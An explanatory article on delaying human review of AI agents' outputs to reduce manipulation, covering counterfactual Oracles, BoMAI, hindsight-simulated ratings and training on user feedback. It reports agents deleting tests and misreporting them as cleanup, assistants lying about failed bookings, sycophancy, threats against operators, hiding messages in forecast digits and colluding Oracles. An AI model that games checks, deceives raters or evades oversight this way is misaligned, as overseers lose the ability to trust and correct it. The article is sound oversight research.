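# Delaying human inspection of AI agents' outputs as a guard against manipulation

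## What delayed inspection is and what it is meant to prevent

Delayed inspection is a way of supervising an AI agent, an AI system that completes a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. People read what the agent has produced only after its run has ended. Under live oversight, an overseer, who may be a person or an automated system standing in for one, watches the agent, answers it or approves its steps while it is still running. People wait because an agent that has stopped can no longer argue with the person judging its work. It may also have less to gain from misleading that person, although this depends on how its developers trained it. However, an overseer who reads the output afterwards can't step in during the run.

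Under live oversight, a developer supervises an agent while it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to run this way by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked for approval before every file write and command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. Suppose a company asks an agent under live oversight to fix a slow invoicing page. Halfway through, the agent proposes deleting an automated test that its change has broken. The developer objects. The agent replies that the test was out of date, and when the developer hesitates, it offers a second explanation. The developer then approves the deletion.

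Under delayed inspection, the same agent works alone. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes such an arrangement in the documentation for its Copilot cloud agent. The agent works on a task in its own temporary development environment and can push code only to a single branch, a separate copy that leaves the main version of the software untouched. When it finishes, it summarizes its changes. A developer then reads the changed code and decides whether to merge it into the main version. Some companies run such agents overnight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, whose research agents return finished changes for review by morning.

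In the invoicing case, the developer finds the deleted test the next day, along with any excuse in the agent's summary, and the agent can't improve on that excuse until the developer replies. GitHub lets reviewers comment on a finished change, and when a comment is addressed to the agent, it resumes work and updates its answer, which restarts the live exchange at a slower pace.

### Four moments

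Discussions of "delay" tend to conflate four events. The agent stops and can take no further action in that run. Its output takes effect, which in the invoicing case happens when the new code goes into the software the company uses. A human reads the output. If the run is part of training, the training process also assigns a reward, a number that rates how good the behaviour was.

These moments can come in several orders, and some may never come. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), for example, announced that an AI reviewer's approval can count toward the number of approvals a change needs before merging. The setting is off by default, but if a company switches it on and requires only one approval, a change could take effect before any person has looked at it. A training process can also assign a reward to the invoicing change within seconds by running the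 remaining tests, whether or not anyone reads the code later.

| Arrangement | Order of the moments | Can the agent respond to the reader? | Can the reader stop this output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live approval | Human reads a step → the step takes effect → further steps → agent stops → reward, if any | Yes | Yes, step by step |
| Held output with later review | Agent stops → human reads → output takes effect; any reward may come before or after the reading | Only if a comment restarts it | Yes |
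| Review after release | Agent stops → output takes effect → human reads; any reward may come before or after the reading | Only if a comment restarts it | No, the reader can only undo or repair it |
| Delayed reward | Agent stops → output takes effect → results appear → human reads and rates → reward | No | Not through the rating |

A held output has no effect outside the system until a reviewer releases it. In batch review, reviewers go through many outputs together at set times, before or after release. Delayed reward is a choice about training, so a developer can combine it with a hold, for example by simulating the results of a change before anyone uses it.

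Research on oversight has its own terms for timing, which do not exactly match this table. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors whose job included reading anonymised logs of students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The paper distinguishes three modes of oversight. In synchronous oversight, people monitor a system in real time and can intervene at once. In asynchronous oversight, they review its operation periodically, through logs or audits. In anticipatory oversight, they shape what the system may do before it operates or between its periods of operation. The paper classes the tutors' work as asynchronous. By the time a tutor opened a log, the student already had the assistant's answer, and the tutor's feedback could affect only later answers.

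The three modes come from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). The paper calls oversight "synchronous with latency" if reviewers go through a batch before the outputs take effect, however long the batch has waited. The test is whether a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. An invoicing change held until a developer reads it on Monday morning is therefore under synchronous oversight, but the oversight would be asynchronous if the change had been merged at midnight and read at the same hour on Monday.

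They also distinguish a gate from a switch. The developer is a gate, and part of the decision, if the change cannot go out without their signature. An overseer who signs everything is still a gate, though a useless one. If the change goes out at noon unless the developer objects, the developer is a switch.

Baum and Laux distinguish between reading an output before and after it takes effect, because they want to know whether a person can prevent a bad decision. For manipulation, it matters more whether the agent has stopped, and so can no longer reply, by the time a person starts to judge its work. "Asynchronous" is therefore a poor synonym for delayed inspection, and GitHub adds to the confusion by using the word in its documentation for an agent that works while its user does something else. The limits on which branch the agent may write to apply whether or not anybody reads its work. They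 are closer to anticipatory oversight, at least where people revise them in light of what the agent has done.

### How training assigns reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model act, scores the result, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can score a chess program by the outcome of its games, but a summary of a code change has no such natural score, so they use people's opinions instead. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

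It works in two stages. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, annotators first see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices like this:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

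If the scores are equal, annotators are equally likely to pick either response, and if A scores two points higher, they would pick A about 88 percent of the time. In the second stage, the main model trains against the reward model. The standard objective, given in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model.

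In offline RLHF, annotators make all their choices before this second stage begins, while in online RLHF, developers keep collecting choices as the model changes. In both forms, the reward model can score a new output immediately, even though the people whose preferences it reproduces may have read the outputs they judged months earlier. Moving a company's code review from the afternoon to the next morning doesn't change this process unless developers use the reviewer's verdict in training.

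An episode is the period over which a training method adds up reward, and nothing after it counts. Developers often treat a natural unit, such as one game or one conversation, as the episode. *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this the "intuitive episode" and warns that it may differ from the "incentivized episode", the period whose consequences training actually pressures the model to consider.

The report illustrates the difference with an agent that can, each day, either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each episode really lasts one day, training favours taking the point. But the surrounding procedure can lengthen the period that training optimises over. If a developer has many copies of a model play a hundred games each, then keeps whichever copy does best in the last game, this favours copies that sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one. Something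 similar could happen with code review. Each run may end before anyone reads the result, but if training also favours agents whose later work reviewers scrutinise less, agents still have an incentive to win reviewers' trust for future runs.

Reward hacking is getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) attributes it to weaknesses in the evaluation process. Wang and colleagues describe it as optimisation that raises the proxy measured in training but lowers the true objective that developers care about. Deleting the invoicing test is a clear example if the training process counts only failed tests.

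Reward hacking and manipulation overlap but are not the same. An agent that deletes a test fools a program, which may not involve a person at all. If the agent's summary calls the deletion "cleanup", it misleads the reader, and it can also mislead a reward model that has learned to score as readers do.

### Manipulation and its three routes

Manipulation here means influencing an overseer's judgement by means other than giving accurate, relevant reasons, such as deception or pressure. If an agent persuades a developer to drop a test by showing that the test checks a feature the company has removed, the agent has not manipulated the developer.

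Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be deliberate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and leaves people free to weigh them. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) doesn't require intent. It counts an agent's communication as manipulative if a human responds in a way that benefits the agent, and does so because the communication bypassed the human's reasoning, put the human in a faulty state of mind or applied pressure. The benefit can simply be higher reward. Under this definition, a summary that misdescribes the change by accident and brings the agent no benefit is a mistake, not manipulation.

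The definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent is better suited to the question of delay, because a developer can't readily establish what a model intends but can ask whether misleading the reviewer would raise its reward. If it would, the agent has what is called a control incentive over the reviewer's opinion, meaning that being able to set that opinion would raise its expected reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that such incentives depend on the system's power to influence people, and that a system that can do so with little effort will often have reason to. Delay might therefore help by reducing that power or by accompanying a change in what earns the reward, and these two remedies address different routes to manipulation.

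An agent that communicates with its overseer while it is running can observe the overseer's reactions and adapt to them. Kenton and colleagues list tactics that include flattery, guilt, playing on fears, making people doubt their own judgement, and threatening to withdraw from the interaction. The last tactic works only during an interaction, and an agent can wear down a particular doubt much more easily once it has heard what the doubt is. Delayed inspection can prevent this exchange for the length of one run, provided that reviewers do not restart the agent with their comments. As a related precaution, Kenton and colleagues suggest having someone other than the person who interacted with the agent evaluate its behaviour.

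An agent can learn manipulative habits from training that rewards whatever pleased past overseers, without ever meeting the person it will mislead. Wang and colleagues mention an authoritative tone and formatting as features that reliably won annotators' approval and that optimisation then exploits. Delaying inspection could prevent some of this if it changes what the reward depends on. A rater who has seen the invoicing page crash for a week is less likely to reward the confident summary that came with it. But if the rater simply reads the summary a day later, with no new information, the training signal will be much the same as without the delay. A delay that a company introduces after training also does not undo what the model has already learned.

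Delay alone cannot stop an agent from manipulating people through the content of its finished output. A developer who opens an invoicing change on Monday still reads the agent's summary and code comments, and any of these can mislead. Flattery and fear also work in writing. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes this problem even for AIs that can only answer questions, since they might manipulate their users "through the content of their answers". The paper's proposed counterfactual Oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer, but the design also depends on giving no reward for the answers people do read. Delay may give the developer time to compare the summary with the session log or ask a colleague, but it doesn't change what the agent wrote.

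## Shutting the system down before anyone reads its answer

The strictest form of delayed inspection applies to an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the Oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers, labelled e, would eventually lead people to release it from confinement. They also assume that escape brings the highest possible reward, so an intelligent Oracle will answer e to any question.

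Suppose the operators instead switch the Oracle off as soon as it has answered, and only then read the answer. The episode is over by then, so nothing the readers do can earn the Oracle any reward, and it has no reason to prefer e. It also has no reason to prefer a good answer, because a careful forecast and a string of random digits both earn nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that this makes the system "totally useless".

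A company that reviews its coding agent's work in the morning doesn't have this problem, because the agent was already rewarded during training. The Oracle also needs a reward, which must depend on how good the answer is rather than on how anyone reacts to it.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle solves this with a random draw. Usually the operators shut the Oracle down, give it a reward of zero and then read its answer. Occasionally an "erasure event", E, happens instead. In that case no person ever sees the answer, and an automated scorer waits for the real outcome and rewards the Oracle for how close the answer was.

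Say a company asks how many customers will complain about its invoicing page next month. Call the true number F and the Oracle's forecast o. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. A common example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If 10 and 20 complaints are equally likely, a forecast of 15 has an expected score of −25, while a forecast of 10 has an expected score of −50.

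With this rule, the Oracle's expected reward works out as

−P(E) × [variance of F given E + (mean of F given E − o)²]

When E happens, nobody reads o, so o can't change how many customers complain. The Oracle therefore can't affect the variance or the mean, only the squared term, which is zero when o equals the mean of F given E. Its best answer is the number of complaints it expects if nobody reads its forecast. The probability of an erasure changes the size of the expected reward but not which answer is best.

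The Oracle no longer gains by giving the answer e. If people read e, the Oracle gets zero reward whatever they do next. If nobody reads it, e can't persuade anyone, and it is a bad forecast.

The Oracle forecasts what would happen if no one read its answer, but usually someone does read it. If it forecasts 400 complaints and the company responds by repairing the page, the true number may be 50. The forecast was still useful, since it warned the company what would happen if it did nothing.

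### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, to show how read and unread forecasts differ. When a forecast was erased unread, company number i earned 26 − i. When the forecast was public, investors and consumers responded to it, and the company earned 0.7 times that amount plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only when its forecast was erased. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because it was predicting what each company would have earned if nobody had seen the forecast.

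Company 20, for example, earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast, so the counterfactual Oracle predicts 6. Once that forecast is public, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 7.8 would also be inaccurate, because the higher forecast would raise the profit again.

| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
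| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

A published forecast o comes true only if o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5. An Oracle scored on its published forecasts can therefore get a perfect score by forecasting 10.5, even if it has no plan to influence investors. That is 75 percent more than the company would have earned if nobody had read the forecast. A forecaster that corrects its last error each time, going from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88, will approach the same number.

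This is a mild case, since investors who believe the 10.5 have received an accurate forecast. It would be more worrying if several different forecasts could each come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an Oracle in this position is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". If it were scored on accuracy, it would score best by picking whichever future is easiest to predict, even if that future is bad for the company.

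The counterfactual Oracle has no such influence over its own score, but its public forecasts are less accurate as a result. Under the experiment's rule, each one is too low by 30 percent of the unread profit. Users who knew the rule could correct for it, but real companies rarely know how investors will respond to a forecast. The experiment also gave the network no way to escape and no real people to persuade, so the claim that erasure removes the incentive to manipulate still rests on the theoretical argument.

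### Questions that a machine can score

An erasure is useful only if an automated scorer can later measure how good the hidden answer was. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an Oracle, and later reminded entrants that each question must include an automated way to check the answer.

The number of complaints next month meets this condition easily. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, "will this medical treatment work" meets it only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure and records the result. Users must therefore commit in advance to running the test whenever they lose the answer. *Contest* applies the same idea to choosing which research team to fund. The funder asks the Oracle which team would most consistently do better than a random rival. After an erasure, the funder picks two teams at random, pays both for a year and compares them. If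 one answer in a hundred is erased, the funder must run about one comparison for every hundred questions.

Finished work, such as a code change, is harder to score, since an agent can lower the number of failed tests by deleting a failing test. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual Oracle asked it what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult task themselves. A company could ask for the code change that its own developer would write. After an erasure, the developer would write the change without seeing the Oracle's version, and a program would measure how similar the two were.

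The measure of similarity then becomes the weak point. One entrant in *Contest* proposed asking the Oracle for the best future posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and comparing its text with the real posts using a machine-learning model. The entrant noted that the Oracle might write text that attacks this model, so users might have to fall back on a simpler measure. But a simpler measure would be worse at recognising that two differently written programs do the same job.

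Predicting human text creates another problem, which even perfect scoring wouldn't solve. A different entrant suggested asking for the most useful message that the users would want to send back to themselves from a week later, but worried that a hostile AI could take control in the meantime and write the message itself. An accurate Oracle would then pass on a manipulative text, even though it had nothing to gain by manipulating anyone. Even without a hostile AI, if the company's developer tends to write misleading summaries, an Oracle that predicts the developer's work accurately will write them too.

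Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth" Oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe, such as "yes" and "no". People always read its answer, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards, so it can still favour self-fulfilling answers. But answers this limited can do little to persuade anyone. A reviewer who receives only "merge" or "don't merge" can't be misled by an explanation, but also loses any useful information it would have contained.

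Splitting a long answer among several such Oracles can undo this protection. Suppose only messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. Two Oracles sending 5 bits each could together produce a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if users can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

### Consulting people only in rare cases

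A person can judge many questions that no program can score. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already combined human judgement with random selection. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) describes his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight", for which a $50,000 grant had been recommended by September 2016. *Human in counterfactual loop*, an article on the reference site Arbital, sets out the method. Whenever a system needs human feedback on an action, it consults a person at random, with a small probability, say 0.001 percent. Whether or not it consults anyone, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

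At that rate people review one decision in 100,000, so they can spend hours on it or discuss it as a group. They can also give their feedback long after the decision. The delay gives them time to think, but the system doesn't wait for their feedback before acting. If it wrongly predicts that a person would approve of deleting a database, it may delete the database before anyone reviews the decision.

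Human feedback also brings back the problem of misleading content. Christiano argues in Arbital that with a strong predictor, the system can fail only if a prediction is wrong or if human oversight would have allowed the same failure. Manipulation can cause the second kind of failure. Suppose a developer would approve deleting a test after reading a summary that calls it "cleanup". A good predictor will forecast the approval, and the system will delete the test. More time to think may help the developer notice the problem, but only if they look beyond the summary.

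Wei Dai (2019) explains a further advantage of the random draw in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Developers choose the training cases only after the system has produced its output, so the system can't tell those cases from the rest. If it behaves well in the cases they check, it should behave equally well in the others. Wei Dai adds that the system's output must not influence whoever produces the correct answer for training. Reviewers could apply this rule to ordinary delayed inspection. For example, a developer could write down what the invoicing fix should do before opening the agent's summary.

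### Reading the answer in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical system that keeps a live human judge but delays the effect on the outside world. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for every remaining step.

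BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it can get. It therefore has no incentive to control anything in the outside world, such as money, allies or other computers.

Cohen and colleagues identify a gap in the argument. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, which someone could change later. BoMAI might come to believe that the stored number is what counts, and then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes it. Past experience can't rule this belief out if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

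Their solution is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world. If this assumption holds and the penalty on memory is strong enough, they prove that BoMAI will, with probability approaching one, eventually settle on models in which outside events don't affect its reward. They also prove that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who guides its exploration.

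The memory assumption has some weak support. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked at ten simulated tasks and found that successful agents tended to use larger neural networks in larger environments. But their proof depends on a different comparison, between an environment and the same environment with more added to it. Also, nobody could build BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

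Even if the proof holds, BoMAI still has a reason to mislead the operator, who reads its text, responds to it and decides its reward before the episode ends. The sealed room does not prevent BoMAI from flattering or pressuring the operator during this exchange. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference.

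Cohen and colleagues don't consider this deception dangerous, because operators can discover a bad answer later and adjust their methods. They suggest asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. This is reasonable if the mistake is easy to reverse. But an operator who leaves the room with a convincing, faulty drug design could still cause harm by using it, even though BoMAI would gain nothing from that.

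BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since BoMAI can act on the world only through the operator. But the threat only has to work until the operator enters the reward, and a frightened operator might not think of that reply in time.

A variant in the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues changes the system's objective to discourage deception. At the end of each episode, the operator states a probability p that some described event will happen. The system's score is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and the system tries to maximise its expected score. If its messages move the operator from 50 to 90 percent, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.11 when the event occurs, but falls to −2.30 when it doesn't. Misleading the operator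 about the event therefore lowers the expected score, but there is no penalty for misleading the operator about anything that has no bearing on the event.

### How a reason to manipulate can return

The counterfactual Oracle avoids BoMAI's live judge, but its safety depends on reward ending with the episode. *Contest* requires the Oracle to receive its reward by the end of a single episode, answer no further questions before then, and be motivated only by that episode. A training method can break the last condition without summing rewards across episodes. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the user Ofer imagined a method that randomly resets any model that fails an episode and leaves successful models unchanged. After many rounds, the surviving model is likely to be one whose actions also help it succeed in later episodes.

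Christiano answered that he wouldn't call such a method episodic, and that most methods in common use do roughly optimise reward within each episode. His answer covers the basic training algorithm, but not a company's later choice of which version to keep. An agent that can leave notes for later runs also has another way to influence them.

The automated scorer also has to resist tampering. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* defends the design by arguing that an Oracle manipulates people because it can learn that doing so earns reward. It therefore proposes keeping the output away from any person or program the Oracle could manipulate, and using a secure scorer instead. But Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Wei Dai's post that the scorer is also a physical system, and that making it unhackable is much like building a perfect box. Wei Dai thought the risk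 would be much smaller if the scorer only stored a number and later calculated its distance from the right answer. Even then, somebody has to supply the right answer, and a hostile government or AI that gained control of the complaints database could reward forecasts that served its own purposes.

Users can accidentally undo the design by repeating the question after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the first Oracle could foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second Oracle's answer. In the company example, if the second Oracle forecasts 6 and its users publish that, the profit will be 7.8, so the first Oracle should forecast 7.8. If the users always ask again after an erasure, and each new Oracle takes this into account, the forecast that is correct for all of them is 10.5, which is also the number that an Oracle scored on published forecasts would choose.

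People are likely to ask again, since a lost answer looks like a fault. *Humans get different counterfactuals* describes a related problem with very rare events, which is that people may react to one by doubting their whole picture of the situation or by trying again. It suggests a probability of about one in a hundred, so that people take the event seriously and arrange commitments or insurance beforehand. More frequent erasures also give the Oracle more training data, since it learns only from erasures, but users lose more answers.

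Several Oracles could also help each other. Armstrong's critique of the design, *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, describes how this might work with two counterfactual Oracles. People will sometimes read the first Oracle's answer while the second's is erased and awaiting a score. The first answer could contain the design of an AI that, once built, would give the second Oracle the highest possible reward. The second Oracle could do the same for the first, so both would gain if both sent such a message, even though neither gains from its own.

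The two Oracles wouldn't need to communicate beforehand to cooperate. Each might reason that a similar system facing the same choice will decide as it does, and a comment on the *Oracle paper* suggests that an Oracle could treat its own answer as evidence of what earlier Oracles answered. Armstrong notes in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that such cooperation is not inevitable. It would depend on how the Oracles make decisions, their incentives and the precautions people take. A company can reduce the risk by never running two Oracles whose forecasts cover the same period, but it can't stop other companies from running theirs.

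### Goals beyond the reward

The argument so far concerns what would earn an Oracle reward, but a trained Oracle might not be trying to earn reward. Training selects for high scores, and models with different goals can score equally well. Wei Dai lists this problem, under the name "inner alignment", among those that counterfactual Oracles leave unsolved. For example, one model might try to make its forecast match the true outcome, while another tries to make the scorer display a good result. The two would behave identically until the second had a chance to tamper with the scorer. A third might forecast accurately so that people will trust it later.

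A commenter on *Contest* points out that developers need evidence that training will produce a model that doesn't manipulate. Showing that manipulation doesn't help a model get a high reward isn't enough.

Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce goals that extend beyond the current episode. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Evan Hubinger argued that such goals may be simpler or more natural for a model to learn. A model that has learned to value rewards later in an episode might also value rewards that come after the episode ends, particularly if its actions affect the next one. Wei Dai replied that gradual training should remove this tendency from an Oracle, because training would penalize it for sacrificing its current score for a future one. But Wei Dai also thought inner alignment could fail in so many ways that blocking them one at a time was a poor strategy.

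An Oracle with outside goals could easily exploit the erasure design. If one answer in a hundred is erased, people read the other 99, and including a manipulative message need not lower the Oracle's score much on the erased one. Armstrong points out in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that an Oracle could hide a message in the least significant part of its output. Changing a forecast from 6 to 6.0137 adds less than 0.0002 to the squared error. Users could remove such a message by rounding every forecast to a whole number, but they have no equally simple way to remove one from a page of text.

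Random selection helps more against frequent manipulation than against rare manipulation. If one in 10,000 of an Oracle's answers contains a manipulative message that would lower its score, and one answer in 100 is erased, the Oracle would lose reward for manipulation only about once in a million answers. Even then, nobody is allowed to read the erased answer, so the scorer would record the attempt only as a poor forecast.

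## Rating an answer after its consequences are known

Most AI assistants learn from the ratings of people who have read their answers, so developers can't hide the answers from the raters as they would with the counterfactual Oracle. But they can choose when to ask for a rating. At the end of a conversation, users haven't yet acted on the advice, so their rating can only reflect how well they expect things to go, and the assistant has just influenced that expectation.

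Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and nobody has recorded the resolution of the cheapest set in the shop. A purchase that meets the need scores 1, one that doesn't scores −1, and no purchase scores 0. If one in five such sets has 8K, buying scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, so a shopper who is told that the resolution is unknown buys nothing and scores 0. If the assistant claims that the set has 8K and the shopper becomes 95 percent sure of it, the shopper expects buying to score 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A rating given at that moment rewards the false claim, even though the claim has lowered the shopper's actual expected score from 0 to −0.6.

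Rating an answer later can give the effects of flattery or pressure time to wear off, and it can let the rater see the answer's results. A developer who waits until the next morning but only reads an agent's code has had time away from the conversation without seeing any results. Running the code a minute after the agent stops shows some results, but leaves almost no time for the flattery or pressure to wear off.

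### Simulating the consequences

Waiting for real results is slow, and it is hard to justify letting people suffer from bad advice to collect ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the results instead. In this method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A "world model", which can be another language model, then generates a plausible outcome. The rater sees this outcome before judging the assistant, and training continues as in ordinary RLHF.

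The method replaces foresight feedback, a rating based on what the rater expects to happen, with hindsight feedback, a rating given after the rater has seen real or simulated results. Liang and colleagues define the value behind each kind of rating as an average over possible states of the world, s:

Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs given z

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs given w

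Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, w is the information the world model has, and EU(s, z) is how well things are expected to turn out for a user in state of mind z if the world is in state s. In both formulas, z affects what the user does next, such as buying the television. In the foresight value alone, z also determines how likely it seems that the television has 8K. For the shopper who believed the false claim, the foresight value is 0.90 and the hindsight value is −0.6.

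This works only if w leaves out what the assistant said. If the world model were given the conversation, it might simulate an 8K television arriving at the shopper's door, as the assistant claimed, and the lie would get a good rating even in hindsight. Liang and colleagues therefore propose keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The assistant then can't distort the simulation by lying, though the simulation may still be inaccurate.

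The assistant can still influence the outcome through the user's choice. If the world model wrongly treated every expensive television as satisfactory, the assistant could raise its ratings by steering users towards expensive ones.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a rater can miss by looking only N steps ahead. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the measured difference between two assistants can be wrong by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With one step per day and γ = 0.9, the maximum error is about 3.1 after ten days and less than 0.05 after fifty. The result depends on discounting, which assumes that distant harm counts for little.

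### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about what to buy in an online shop, where to eat and which online course to take. In each task, the assistant sees the price and eight features of each of three options. A feature may be present, absent or unspecified. The user has one essential requirement but can't see the features, so they must ask the assistant about it.

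The true utility score is 0 if the user chooses nothing and −1 if the chosen option lacks the essential feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and raters in training in place of people, and the assistants were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each task, the simulated customers compared 10,000 pairs of conversations for training. To check the simulation, Liang and colleagues gave ten of the shopping scenarios to 30 people each. In all ten, the majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer. The simulated purchases matched people's purchases 95 percent of the time.

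In the shopping task, one assistant trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, the average rating was 0.41 and the true utility was 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

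The simulated customers in these runs had only "partial hindsight", meaning they learned nothing about the options they had turned down. Liang and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Because the dishwasher met the requirement, the result gave the customer no reason to complain about having paid $180 more.

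### What people said before and after learning the result

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants received a requirement, asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, a choice the study used to measure regret.

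| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same for both assistants, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better one. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they actually did.

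This experiment tests knowledge of results. It provides almost no evidence about distance, because participants typically finished the session in about five minutes. It also doesn't test live pressure, because participants chose from a few fixed questions and the assistant's replies were written in advance.

### Training on users' ratings

User ratings are free, so developers have a reason to train on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on how this could go wrong. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

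In one task, an assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users would have punished this lie if they had given their ratings at the airport. Williams and colleagues then removed from the training data the conversations that another model judged harmful. The assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning the weather in New York. Users who stayed at home would never find out that the booking had failed, even if they gave their ratings later.

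In another task, users did act before they rated. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the risks. When they rated, the users knew only the pleasant early result. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it illustrates the wider objection that rewarding outcomes can encourage a system to take several steps towards an outcome that only looks good.

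Averages over many users can hide such behaviour. In a therapy task, Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, but behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

A few months later, OpenAI withdrew a model that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) in check. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. By April 27, it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and it began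 a full rollback the next day. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback".

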